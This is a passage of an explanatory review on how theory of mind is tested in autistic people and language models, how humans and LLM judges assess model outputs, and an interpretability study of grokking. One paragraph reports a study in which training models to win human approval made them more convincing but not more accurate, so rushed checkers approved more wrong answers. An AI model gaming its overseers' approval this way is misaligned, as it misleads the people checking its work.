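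LaCroix also argues that the marble question has more than one reasonable answer. In video demonstrations, experimenters sometimes call the second doll "naughty Anne", so a child might expect Sally to guess that Anne has moved the marble again. But non-autistic children would have heard the same words, and most of them chose the basket. This could explain the 1985 result only if autistic children were much more likely to reason that way, which nobody seems to have tested.

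### A false-belief test without words

If language were the main obstacle, autistic children should do better on a false-belief test that doesn't require it. In *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children*, Ellis, Moss and colleagues (2025) gave 74 children three spoken false-belief tests, including the marble test, and a fourth that only tracked their eye movements. Some of the children had fragile X syndrome or Cornelia de Lange syndrome, genetic conditions that often involve intellectual disability and autistic traits.

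In the eye-tracking test, children watched films in which a person sees a puppet put an object into one of two boxes. The person turns away, and the puppet takes the object out and leaves with it. When the person turns back, two windows light up with a chime. Practice films had taught the children that this meant the person was about to reach for the object. A child who follows the person's false belief should look at the box where the person last saw it. The score was

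(time on the expected box − time on the other box) / (time on both boxes)

It runs from −1 to 1, and a child who looks at both boxes equally scores 0, which counts as chance.

| Group | Children | Spoken tests | At or below chance on the eye-tracking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 34 | highest scores | 12 (35%) |
| Autistic | 22 | lower scores | 14 (64%) |
| Fragile X syndrome | 9 | mostly near zero | 4 (44%) |
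| Cornelia de Lange syndrome | 9 | mostly near zero | 2 (22%) |

The autistic children scored lower than the non-autistic children on both kinds of test, while the children with the two syndromes did badly only on the spoken tests. Vocabulary was related to the autistic and non-autistic children's spoken scores but not to any group's eye movements. Language therefore seems to affect the spoken tests without explaining the whole difference between these two groups. In the practice films, the autistic children looked ahead to the right place as often as the others, so they had evidently understood the signal.

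Ellis and colleagues write in their abstract that spoken tests may hide autistic children's true abilities. Their results fit that explanation better for the children with genetic syndromes than for the autistic children. They also suggest that some autistic children may use language to pass spoken tests despite difficulty with theory of mind.

However, the eye-tracking test also has problems. Only the non-autistic group looked at the expected box reliably more than chance. Each syndrome group had nine children, so it is hard to say how well those children did. When the person in the film had watched the object move, and so knew where it was, even the non-autistic children did not reliably look at the right box. The researchers left those trials out of the comparison. If most children follow other people's beliefs automatically, as the test assumes, they should have managed these trials too.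 Gernsbacher and Yergeau also note that other researchers have struggled to repeat results from tests of this kind. Using the triangle animations, Chahboun, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Windows to the Social Mind*, found instead that autistic children's gaze matched that of their peers but their spoken descriptions scored lower.

### Why many researchers still see a difference

Reviews that combine many studies generally find that autistic people score lower than non-autistic people on theory of mind tests. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, which covers tests with still pictures, reports a gap of about half a standard deviation. *Autism and Religion* cites a review of 3,205 autistic and 3,675 non-autistic adults in which the autistic adults did worse on every kind of theory of mind task. Wilson found a medium-sized gap on the triangle animations.

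A gap of half a standard deviation is much smaller than would be expected if autistic people lacked the ability. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 31% of autistic people score above the non-autistic average. Lower scores aren't specific to autism either, since the review of psychiatric conditions found them in every condition it covered, including depression (0.43 standard deviations lower) and schizophrenia (0.96).

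Combining studies reduces chance error but can't correct a fault they share, such as a heavy demand for language. An experiment is more informative if it uses similar material and varies how much theory of mind is needed. Wu, Biondo and colleagues (2020), in *Mentalising and conversation-following in autism*, showed videos of social situations to 30 autistic and 43 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults' difficulty following a conversation depended on how much they had to infer about people's thoughts, not on how many people were talking. The conversations that required more inference may also have been harder in other ways, but the effort of keeping track of several speakers is unlikely to explain the result.

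*Judging meaning*, a study of autistic and non-autistic adults, found mostly small differences between the groups and no separate difficulty with theory of mind. Scores on social tests correlated with scores on grammar and on drawing inferences from stories. The researchers also point out that autistic people can do reasonably well on such tests and still have substantial difficulties in everyday social life. Tests can therefore miss real difficulties as well as suggest ones that don't exist.

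Some researchers want to replace the tests. According to *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, a summary by the Centre for Research in Autism and Education (CRAE), Long, Catmur and Bird argued in 2025 that many tests confuse working out what someone thinks with recognising an emotion, and that others have no clearly correct answer. They recommend starting with a task based on videos of practice job interviews, in which the people filmed report what they were thinking. Their reports provide a right answer that doesn't depend on what most viewers would guess.

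The evidence indicates that autistic people score moderately lower on average than non-autistic people on these tests, partly because of language. It does not support the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, and a single low score is weak evidence about the person who got it.

### Early passes by language models

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent GPT models could pass most of a set of false-belief tests. In one test, a character called Sam finds a bag full of popcorn, can't see inside and reads the label, which says "chocolate". The models correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. In the version of the study Kosinski published in 2024, a model passed a test only if it answered correctly on all eight variations of a story, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 passed 75% of the 40 tests, about as many as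 six-year-olds had passed in earlier research.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, answered the 2023 report within weeks by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. In another, Sam couldn't read, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. GPT-3.5 had apparently learned how stories about misleading labels usually end, and it did not take into account what Sam could see or understand. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score.

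Giving a failure more weight than the successes is reasonable when the failure reveals the rule behind them, as the failure with the transparent bag seems to. It would be too strict as a general principle, because people also make odd mistakes on reworded questions. Making the bag transparent also tests whether a model connects transparent plastic with being able to see inside, which is knowledge about objects as well as minds. But a system that cannot make that connection will often be wrong about what people believe.

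Later models did better, though not perfectly. *XToM* (2025) scores belief questions separately from fact questions, which test whether a model has followed the material. In English, GPT-4o answered 90% of the fact questions correctly but only 54% of the belief questions. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its belief score rose to 73% and its fact score hardly changed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also links reasoning to steadier performance on these tests. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues write that the best models match people on many theory of mind tests but can still fail after simple changes to the format.

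### A model that would not commit itself

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on several theory of mind tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of them, but not on the faux pas test. Holl-Etten and colleagues put GPT-4's score on that test at about 60%, compared with about 90% for people. GPT-4 usually noticed that a remark could cause offence. It lost marks when asked whether the speaker had known or remembered the fact that made the remark awkward, because it tended to reply that the story didn't include that information.

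Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer that the speaker didn't know, it might have considered both possibilities and been unable to choose between them, or it might have made the inference but avoided stating it as a fact. To find out, they asked which possibility was more likely. In the surprise party story, this would mean asking whether it was more likely that Sarah remembered or that she didn't. A model that hadn't made the inference, or couldn't choose, should do little better than guessing, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

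A model could also get full marks on the new question by always saying that the speaker didn't know, so the researchers wrote more versions of the stories, including some that implied the speaker did know. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, so it was not repeating one answer. Llama 2 had scored higher than people on the original test, where "no" was always the right answer. Its responses to the new stories suggested a bias towards saying people didn't know things. The original scoring had therefore underestimated GPT-4 and overestimated Llama 2.

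According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, Strachan's team also tried giving credit for uncertain answers to the original question, but this raised the GPT models' scores only slightly. The case that GPT-4 was being cautious therefore depends mainly on the likelihood question and its control stories. These are convincing together because they show that GPT-4 could draw the inference and did so from the details of the story.

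LaCroix reports that autistic commentators have made a similar complaint about the marble question. They suggest it would be better to answer that Sally will very probably look in the basket, but might look in the box or not look at all. In both cases, scoring that accepts only a definite answer can mark a careful one as wrong.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 LLMs all 192 versions of Trott's 12 stories. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places as the next word, instead of asking it a question. This makes it possible to test base models, which are trained only to predict text. Van Duijn and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, cite it as support for the idea that a base model's probabilities may reveal an ability its answers would not. The study didn't collect written answers, so it cannot measure that difference.

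The wording of the last sentence mattered a great deal. Half the versions ended with "Ed goes to get the keys from the ...", and the other half with "Ed thinks the keys are in the ...". The table gives the results for three base models from the OLMo 2 family, whose training data is public. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much more often a model chose the old place when Ed hadn't seen the move than when he had. A perfect model would score 100, and one that ignored what Ed saw would score 0.

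| Parameters | Wording | Correct when Ed didn't see | Correct when Ed saw | Effect of what Ed saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | goes | 4% | 100% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | thinks | 56% | 69% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | goes | 54% | 90% | 44 points |
| 13 billion | thinks | 94% | 19% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | goes | 83% | 75% | 58 points |
| 32 billion | thinks | 98% | 35% | 33 points |

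An evaluator who used only false-belief stories with the word "thinks" would give the 13-billion-parameter model 94%, higher than the 83% that people scored on false-belief stories. But that model also chose the old place in 81% of the stories where Ed had watched the keys move. When the stories used "goes" instead of "thinks", its false-belief score was much lower, yet its choices depended more on what Ed had seen. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Both models' choices depended partly on what Ed knew, but less than the high score suggested.

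Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from how people use the word. We tend to say that someone "thinks" something when they may be wrong, and "knows" it when they are right. "Thinks" can therefore push a model towards a place where the keys aren't. It seems to affect people similarly, so the bias doesn't prove that the models completely lack understanding. Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the OLMo results, because the researchers searched the likely sources in the training data and found none of the 192 items. The data may still include many other stories of the same type.

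Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of the wording, but training them to reason increased it. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning makes models more reliable. However, the experiment scored only the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out any working.

### Whether higher scores help in conversation

A person taking one of these tests reads about other people's misunderstandings, but in conversation they have to notice their own. Van Duijn and colleagues say that models that correctly predict what someone believes do not always act on the prediction. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that raise GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1's scores on theory of mind tests also make the models better at talking with people. Some of the methods prompted the model to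 consider the other person's perspective, and others trained it further on false-belief stories rewritten in the first person.

In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, the methods changed the models' overall accuracy by −1.8 to +0.3 percentage points, with no reliable improvement. They helped more in simulated counselling, where GPT-4o's ratings rose reliably, but some versions of Llama got lower ratings for safety and ethics. Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people to discuss a problem they chose, such as a crisis at work. In each of three rounds, the participants ranked replies from different versions of a model without knowing which version wrote each one. The researchers concluded that the improvements were often too small for users to notice.

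The mathematics result is unsurprising, since solving an equation for someone requires little insight into their beliefs. The counselling result is more relevant, and it suggests that raising a model's test score does little to help the people who talk to it. The study compared versions of the same model, so it cannot show how well any version understood the participants.

### Comparing models' scores with autistic people's

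Some researchers have compared LLMs directly with autistic people. The title of a 2024 paper by Margherita Attanasio and colleagues asks whether ChatGPT has a "typical or atypical" theory of mind. Holl-Etten and colleagues summarise the results. On an Italian test similar to Strange Stories, GPT-4 scored 100%, much like non-autistic people, and GPT-3.5 scored 84%. On a test of attributing emotions to characters, GPT-4 scored 65% and GPT-3.5 scored 53%, similar to autistic people's performance.

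Calling the models' emotion scores "atypical" in the sense used for autistic people would be a mistake, because the same score can have different causes. An autistic person might struggle to name an emotion, or might name a reasonable one that the test's designers didn't expect. A model might lose marks for listing several emotions, and Attanasio's team found that the models gave wordy answers and needed extra prompts to be precise. To show that the scores had a common cause, researchers would at least need to compare the mistakes question by question.

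Holl-Etten and colleagues gave three tests used in autism research to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in English and German. They ran each test ten times, and two people marked every answer using the original manuals. On the faux pas test, GPT-4 scored close to non-autistic people and higher than people with autistic traits. It matched or beat non-autistic people on the other two tests. Up to 42% of its answers contained expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe". The paper appeared in 2026, but the team collected the answers in November 2023, so the results are for models that are now very old.

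GPT-4's better faux pas score may be partly due to the instructions. In pilot trials, the models had often offered several possible answers, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to discourage this. Scores can also vary between teams, as they did on the Hinting Task, which asks what a character is indirectly requesting. One team scored GPT-4 at about 67%, close to the average for people with schizophrenia in an earlier study, while Strachan's team scored it at nearly 100%. Since scores for models with the same name can differ this much, a match with a particular group of people may reflect the prompt or the marking more than the model's abilities.

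The tests' demand for language also affects people and LLMs differently. A child who has trouble following a long story may lose marks despite understanding the characters, while an LLM can process a written story easily. Many of the tests are decades old, so they may be in a model's training data. Holl-Etten and colleagues used German partly to reduce this risk, but a model can apply what it learned in English to a translated story. The same faux pas test could therefore underestimate an autistic child's understanding and overestimate a model's.

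GPT-4's higher score than people with autistic traits shows that it can answer questions about short written stories in which the important details have already been picked out. It does not show that GPT-4 understands people, or that autistic people lack that understanding. An autistic person who fails the test may still know very well when a friend is upset, from years of knowing that friend.

Holl-Etten and colleagues hope LLMs could help autistic people interpret irony, sarcasm and awkward remarks. A high score on the faux pas test is weak evidence that a model could do this, because real conversations are longer and people leave more unsaid in them. A more useful trial would let autistic people ask a model about their own conversations, then check its explanations with the people who made the remarks.

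## Studies of the people and programs that do the judging

Even a well-designed test needs someone to interpret its results. A person who has seen a model answer a few questions has to guess what else it can do, and a grader has to decide what makes a written answer good. Researchers have begun to test these judges too, including LLMs that grade other LLMs' work.

### What people conclude from one answer

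Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use an LLM's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. They used questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements. They call the rule people follow in revising their estimates the human generalization function.

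People usually left their estimate unchanged when questions were paired at random, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. BERT's predictions suggest that mistakes change people's estimates more often than successes do. It predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, seeing an LLM correctly answer a basic question about colour would do little to change people's view of how well it knows chemistry, but seeing it get that question wrong probably would change it.

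This is a reasonable way to judge people, because someone who knows advanced material has usually mastered the basics. Vafa and colleagues show how it can fail with an LLM. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After a short trial, a user might give the first model only arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics. Suppose the user has ten questions of each type:

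| | Questions the user hands over | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 arithmetic | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 10 arithmetic, 10 single-variable, 10 multivariable | 20 | 10 |

Model B can do everything Model A can and more, but it gets only 67% of its questions right, compared with 100% for Model A. Whether the user is worse off with Model B depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, Model B is worth 20 − 10c and Model A is worth 10, so Model B is the worse choice when c is greater than 1.

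To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight LLMs:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the probability people give to the model answering correctly, and α is the extra weight on mistakes. The researchers averaged this over many pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. When mistakes and successes counted equally, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and a small model called Alpaca scored worst (0.466). When α was 99, which suits users who rely on a model only when they are at least 99% sure it is right, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca best (0.392).

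The reversal is small. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%. These beliefs were also estimated by BERT rather than collected from people who had watched each model. The reversal does not show that people reason badly. GPT-4 gets more of the initial questions right, so anyone who learns from evidence will trust it more, including on the questions it will get wrong.

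A small extra experiment compared predictions about LLMs with predictions about people, using 585 pairs of questions in school chemistry and logic. Participants knew that the answers came from either people or AI, but not which, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain why their predictions fitted the people better. People's abilities are probably correlated in more predictable ways than LLMs' are. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) presents this as a general finding, though two kinds of question are too few to support that. The finding does fit with *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence otherwise.

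### When a mistake looks strange

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people assume that what is hard for them is also hard for AI. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems and the average person solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people find hard, though their expectations fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as when they were predicting a person's answers.

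In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or the AI should attempt a problem, then learned whether the attempt had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Choosing humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for always choosing the AI. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything if it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% if the researchers had presented it as a "black box". The researchers picked problems likely to produce this mistake, so the percentages don't indicate how common it is elsewhere.

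The same habit can make people give up on a system that is usually right. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Other parents had rated the mistakes equally useless, but some were easier to understand. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than a comparison of baby food brands. The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few parents then used the chatbot, about 6 in one group and 15 in the other.

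Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so a parent who gave up on it because of one odd reply underestimated it. First impressions of autistic people also depend heavily on manner, but in that case the error harms a person. The parents had some excuse, because the researchers showed them only failures, and a reply about baby food is some evidence that a system has lost track of the question.

A later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found no clear extra penalty for the strange mistake of failing at an easy task. In it, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake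 to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 after mistakes on complex ones, which is not a reliable difference. The team designed the experiment to detect a gap of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept odd mistakes if they can see the pattern in them. The diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to see, whereas the parents had no obvious way to predict when Dewey would go wrong. This explanation would reconcile the two results, but confirming it requires an experiment that separately varies how strange the mistakes are and how predictable they are.

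### Long and confident answers

The length of a written explanation can affect how people judge it as much as its content does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read an LLM's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were trivia, and others came from academic subjects that few participants knew well. For 179 participants, the researchers varied how sure the answer sounded and how long it was. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

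People trusted an answer more when it sounded more certain and when its explanation was longer. To find out whether the longer explanations helped, the researchers calculated the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, so the longer text made people more confident but no better at recognising mistakes.

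The models had better information than they gave their readers. By the same measure, the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. In a 2025 announcement from UC Irvine, Steyvers calls this a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". The gap narrowed when the team kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's probability. Even then, people did no better at answering the questions themselves.

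Steyvers and colleagues also conclude that people generally overestimate LLMs, but their choice of questions may have exaggerated this. They deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would seem to overestimate the models on these questions. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of explanation length, because the same questions appeared with long and short explanations.

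*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result from 28 people who tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Tom Hosking and colleagues had found earlier that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded assertive.

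Developers use human ratings to train models, so these weaknesses can shape what the models learn. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval on reading questions and programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate, and people who had only a few minutes to check the answers approved more of the wrong ones than before.

### Models that grade other models

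Human ratings are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM to grade answers. It may pick the better of two answers to a question or score a single answer. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But this agreement doesn't prove that the judgments are accurate, because people and an LLM could share the same bias, such as overrating long answers.

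An LLM can also be a poor substitute for human judges. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an LLM standing in for the participants matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much worse than BERT at predicting when people would change their minds, although BERT was trained on thousands of examples and GPT-4 was given ten.

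Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. A high score for its own work is not enough to show this, because a strong model may really have written the better answer. One way to allow for quality is to look only at answers that people preferred:

self-preference = P(judge agrees | its own answer) − P(judge agrees | another's answer)

Suppose a model judges its own answers against another model's. It agrees with people 90% of the time when they prefer its answer, but only 65% of the time when they prefer the other model's. Its self-preference is the difference between these invented figures, 25 percentage points.

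In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that LLMs scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The models could also pick out their own writing more often than chance, and training that made them better at this strengthened the preference. A simpler explanation than deliberate favouritism is that a model's own writing is the kind of text most predictable to it.

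Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which they calculate from the probability of the whole text:

perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that LLM judges rated low-perplexity answers higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A judge's preference for its own answers may therefore be mostly a preference for familiar text. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate this familiarity.

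The size of the bias depends on the task, and not all self-preference is a mistake. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested models as judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. When a strong model was wrong, however, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own wrong answer. Having models write out a long chain of reasoning before judging reduced this harmful self-preference.

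Another common correction is to use a judge from a different developer, which stops a model from grading its own work. But LLMs train on much of the same text, so they probably find similar writing predictable. Blind scoring has the same weakness, since hiding an author's name doesn't change the style. Developers have replaced most of the models in these experiments, so today's judges may be more or less biased.

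### How models judge autistic communication

An LLM judge may also have learned norms about how people should talk. For *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (2025), Haroon, Haroon and colleagues had GPT-4o write 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker is direct or literal, as many autistic people are. An autistic co-author and two autistic advisers revised the dialogues. In one, someone says "His words cut like a knife", and the other person asks whether anyone is bleeding.

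The researchers then asked GPT-4o to act as a "communication expert" and say whether the first speaker, the second, both or neither needed to improve. They repeated the question with a sentence saying that one speaker was autistic, with a sentence asking for a neurodiversity-informed stance, and with both sentences. The table shows how often GPT-4o said that only the direct or literal speaker should improve.

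| What the second speaker does | No extra sentence | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity-informed stance | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an indirect request | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Takes a figure of speech literally | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Speaks bluntly | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

GPT-4o held only the first speaker responsible in at most 2% of cases. Mentioning autism did not always help the direct speaker. GPT-4o sometimes argued that the other person might be the autistic one and need a more detailed reply.

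With the extra sentences, GPT-4o went from blaming one person to blaming nobody. This doesn't match Milton's account. If a misunderstanding has two sides, the natural answer is that both speakers could improve, and GPT-4o almost never gave that answer. Asking for a neurodiversity-informed stance also hints at the desired answer, so the fall to 1% may show that GPT-4o followed instructions rather than judged better.

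Some of the criticism may be fair. In one of the blunt dialogues, someone mentions taking up photography, and the other person reminds them that their painting phase didn't last and tells them not to get their hopes up. Many people would find that unkind, perhaps including many autistic people. To know how far GPT-4o's standards differ from theirs, researchers would need both autistic and non-autistic people to judge the same dialogues.

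*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* describes a less direct test, in which the smaller GPT-4o-mini played four students working on a group assignment. In each of 120 runs, the researchers described one student as autistic. After every conversation, the model answered questions as each student in it. Answering as a non-autistic student, it reported difficulties after 58% of conversations with the autistic student and 43% of those with another non-autistic student. The researchers rotated the autistic label among the four students, so other traits are unlikely to explain the gap.

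The answers depended heavily on the question. When the question was about difficulties caused by the partner's autism, the figure for non-autistic students fell to 35%. When the model played the autistic student, it attributed difficulties to the partner not being autistic 76% of the time. It also tended to describe the autistic student as struggling and the others as responsible for making allowances. These results are not evidence about real students, because one model wrote both sides of every conversation and then judged them.

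Practising with a simulated autistic partner may affect how people judge real autistic people. In the NeuroWise experiment, Tang and colleagues had 30 non-autistic adults talk to an LLM playing an autistic person whose Friday routine had been disrupted. The 15 who received no coaching moved 0.3 points on a seven-point scale towards the view that autistic people should be the ones to change, while the 15 who received coaching moved 0.6 points the other way. The groups were small, and the scale had two questions.

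In another experiment, in May 2025, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Eighteen were myths, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy, and the rest were true. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports error rates of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for people, and concludes that LLMs spread autism myths more than people do.

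The paper's figures cast doubt on that conclusion. For individual statements, people agreed with the average myth only about 22% of the time and failed to agree with the average true statement about 28% of the time. Any average of those two numbers would be below 36.2%. People's average agreement with all the statements, true and false, was about 37%, which is much closer. If the researchers used that agreement as the error rate, agreeing with a true statement would have counted as an error, and the models' higher figure could even reflect better knowledge. The paper does not give the models' answers to individual statements, so readers cannot check this.

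### What a biased judge does to a score

Grading more answers does not remove a judge's consistent preference. Suppose the score for each answer is

score = quality + b × style + random error

where style is 1 for a direct answer and 0 for a conventional one, and b is the judge's bias. Over many answers, the random errors cancel out but b does not. If b is −0.5 on a ten-point scale, a system that answers directly 80% of the time will score 0.3 points lower than an equally good one that does so 20% of the time, whether the test has a thousand questions or a million.

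Haroon and colleagues' result suggests that b could be negative for direct or literal replies, though their dialogues were about manners and had no correct answers to grade. They also cite an audit in which LLMs tended to give lower scores to résumés that mentioned autism-related achievements, such as scholarships and leadership awards, so bias can come from content as well as style. When an LLM grades other LLMs, the same kind of bias could lower the score of a correct but blunt answer and raise the score of a polite but wrong one.

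A developer who uses such scores in training also teaches the judge's preferences to the next model. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, argue that human preference data already teaches models the majority's norms. Their experiment tested how models write rather than how they judge. They asked ten LLMs to rewrite 2,120 Reddit sentences, once as an autistic person and once as a non-autistic person. In the seven models whose output they could analyse, the autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording (by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) but preserved the meaning equally well. One model, Mistral NeMo, often printed a heading for the autistic version and nothing underneath. These failures show that some models write badly in an autistic person's voice, but not that preference data is the cause.

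Autistic people could help set a fairer standard for LLM judges, but they don't all share the same standard. Rizvi and colleagues asked two autistic adults to decide independently whether each of 100 sentences was ableist, and the two adults disagreed about 52.

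## Evidence from inside the model

Graders usually see only what a model writes. Interpretability researchers also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They work out what different parts of the model respond to, then alter a part and see whether the answer changes. This can reveal whether a right answer came from a general procedure or from stored answers, and whether a model that answered wrongly still has a procedure that works.

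*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The model did this reliably, but when the researchers looked inside the network, they found that it was using a shortcut based on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in the training data. Swapping one name for another often reversed the model's classification. An evaluator could have found this by swapping names, without looking inside the network, but would first have had to suspect that the names mattered.

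### Clock arithmetic

The clearest results come from small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a maximum. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 8 + 6 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it repeatedly on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and each pass through these is called an epoch. The network soon got all of these sums right but did badly on the rest until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

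The finished network puts each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer to a + b, the network scores every candidate c:

score(c) = cos(w × (a + b − c))

Here w is the angle for one step. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible, but on a circle with 30° steps the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses several circles with different steps and adds up the scores. With a second circle whose steps are 150°, the sum 8 + 6 works out like this:

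| Candidate | 30° steps | 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores a whole point higher than the next-highest answers, 4 and 12. The 113-hour network used five circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five from its computation, it did no better than guessing, but when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than the intact network.

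They also followed the network through its training. Until about epoch 1,400 it mostly memorised. Between then and epoch 9,400 it built the circle procedure, but its results on new sums stayed poor. After that, the memorised answers faded and the network began to get new sums right. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as "noise" that heavily hampered the general procedure until the network removed them.

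Nanda and colleagues filtered the network's output to keep only the contribution of the five circles. The errors in this filtered output began to fall long before the ordinary test results improved, so an evaluator testing new sums at epoch 9,000 would have wrongly concluded that the network had only memorised. The filter didn't supply the answers itself, because the errors stayed high during the first 1,400 epochs even when it was applied. But the researchers knew which circles to keep only because they had studied the finished network. The network's procedure also kept improving after epoch 9,400, so memorised answers were probably not the only reason for the earlier failures.

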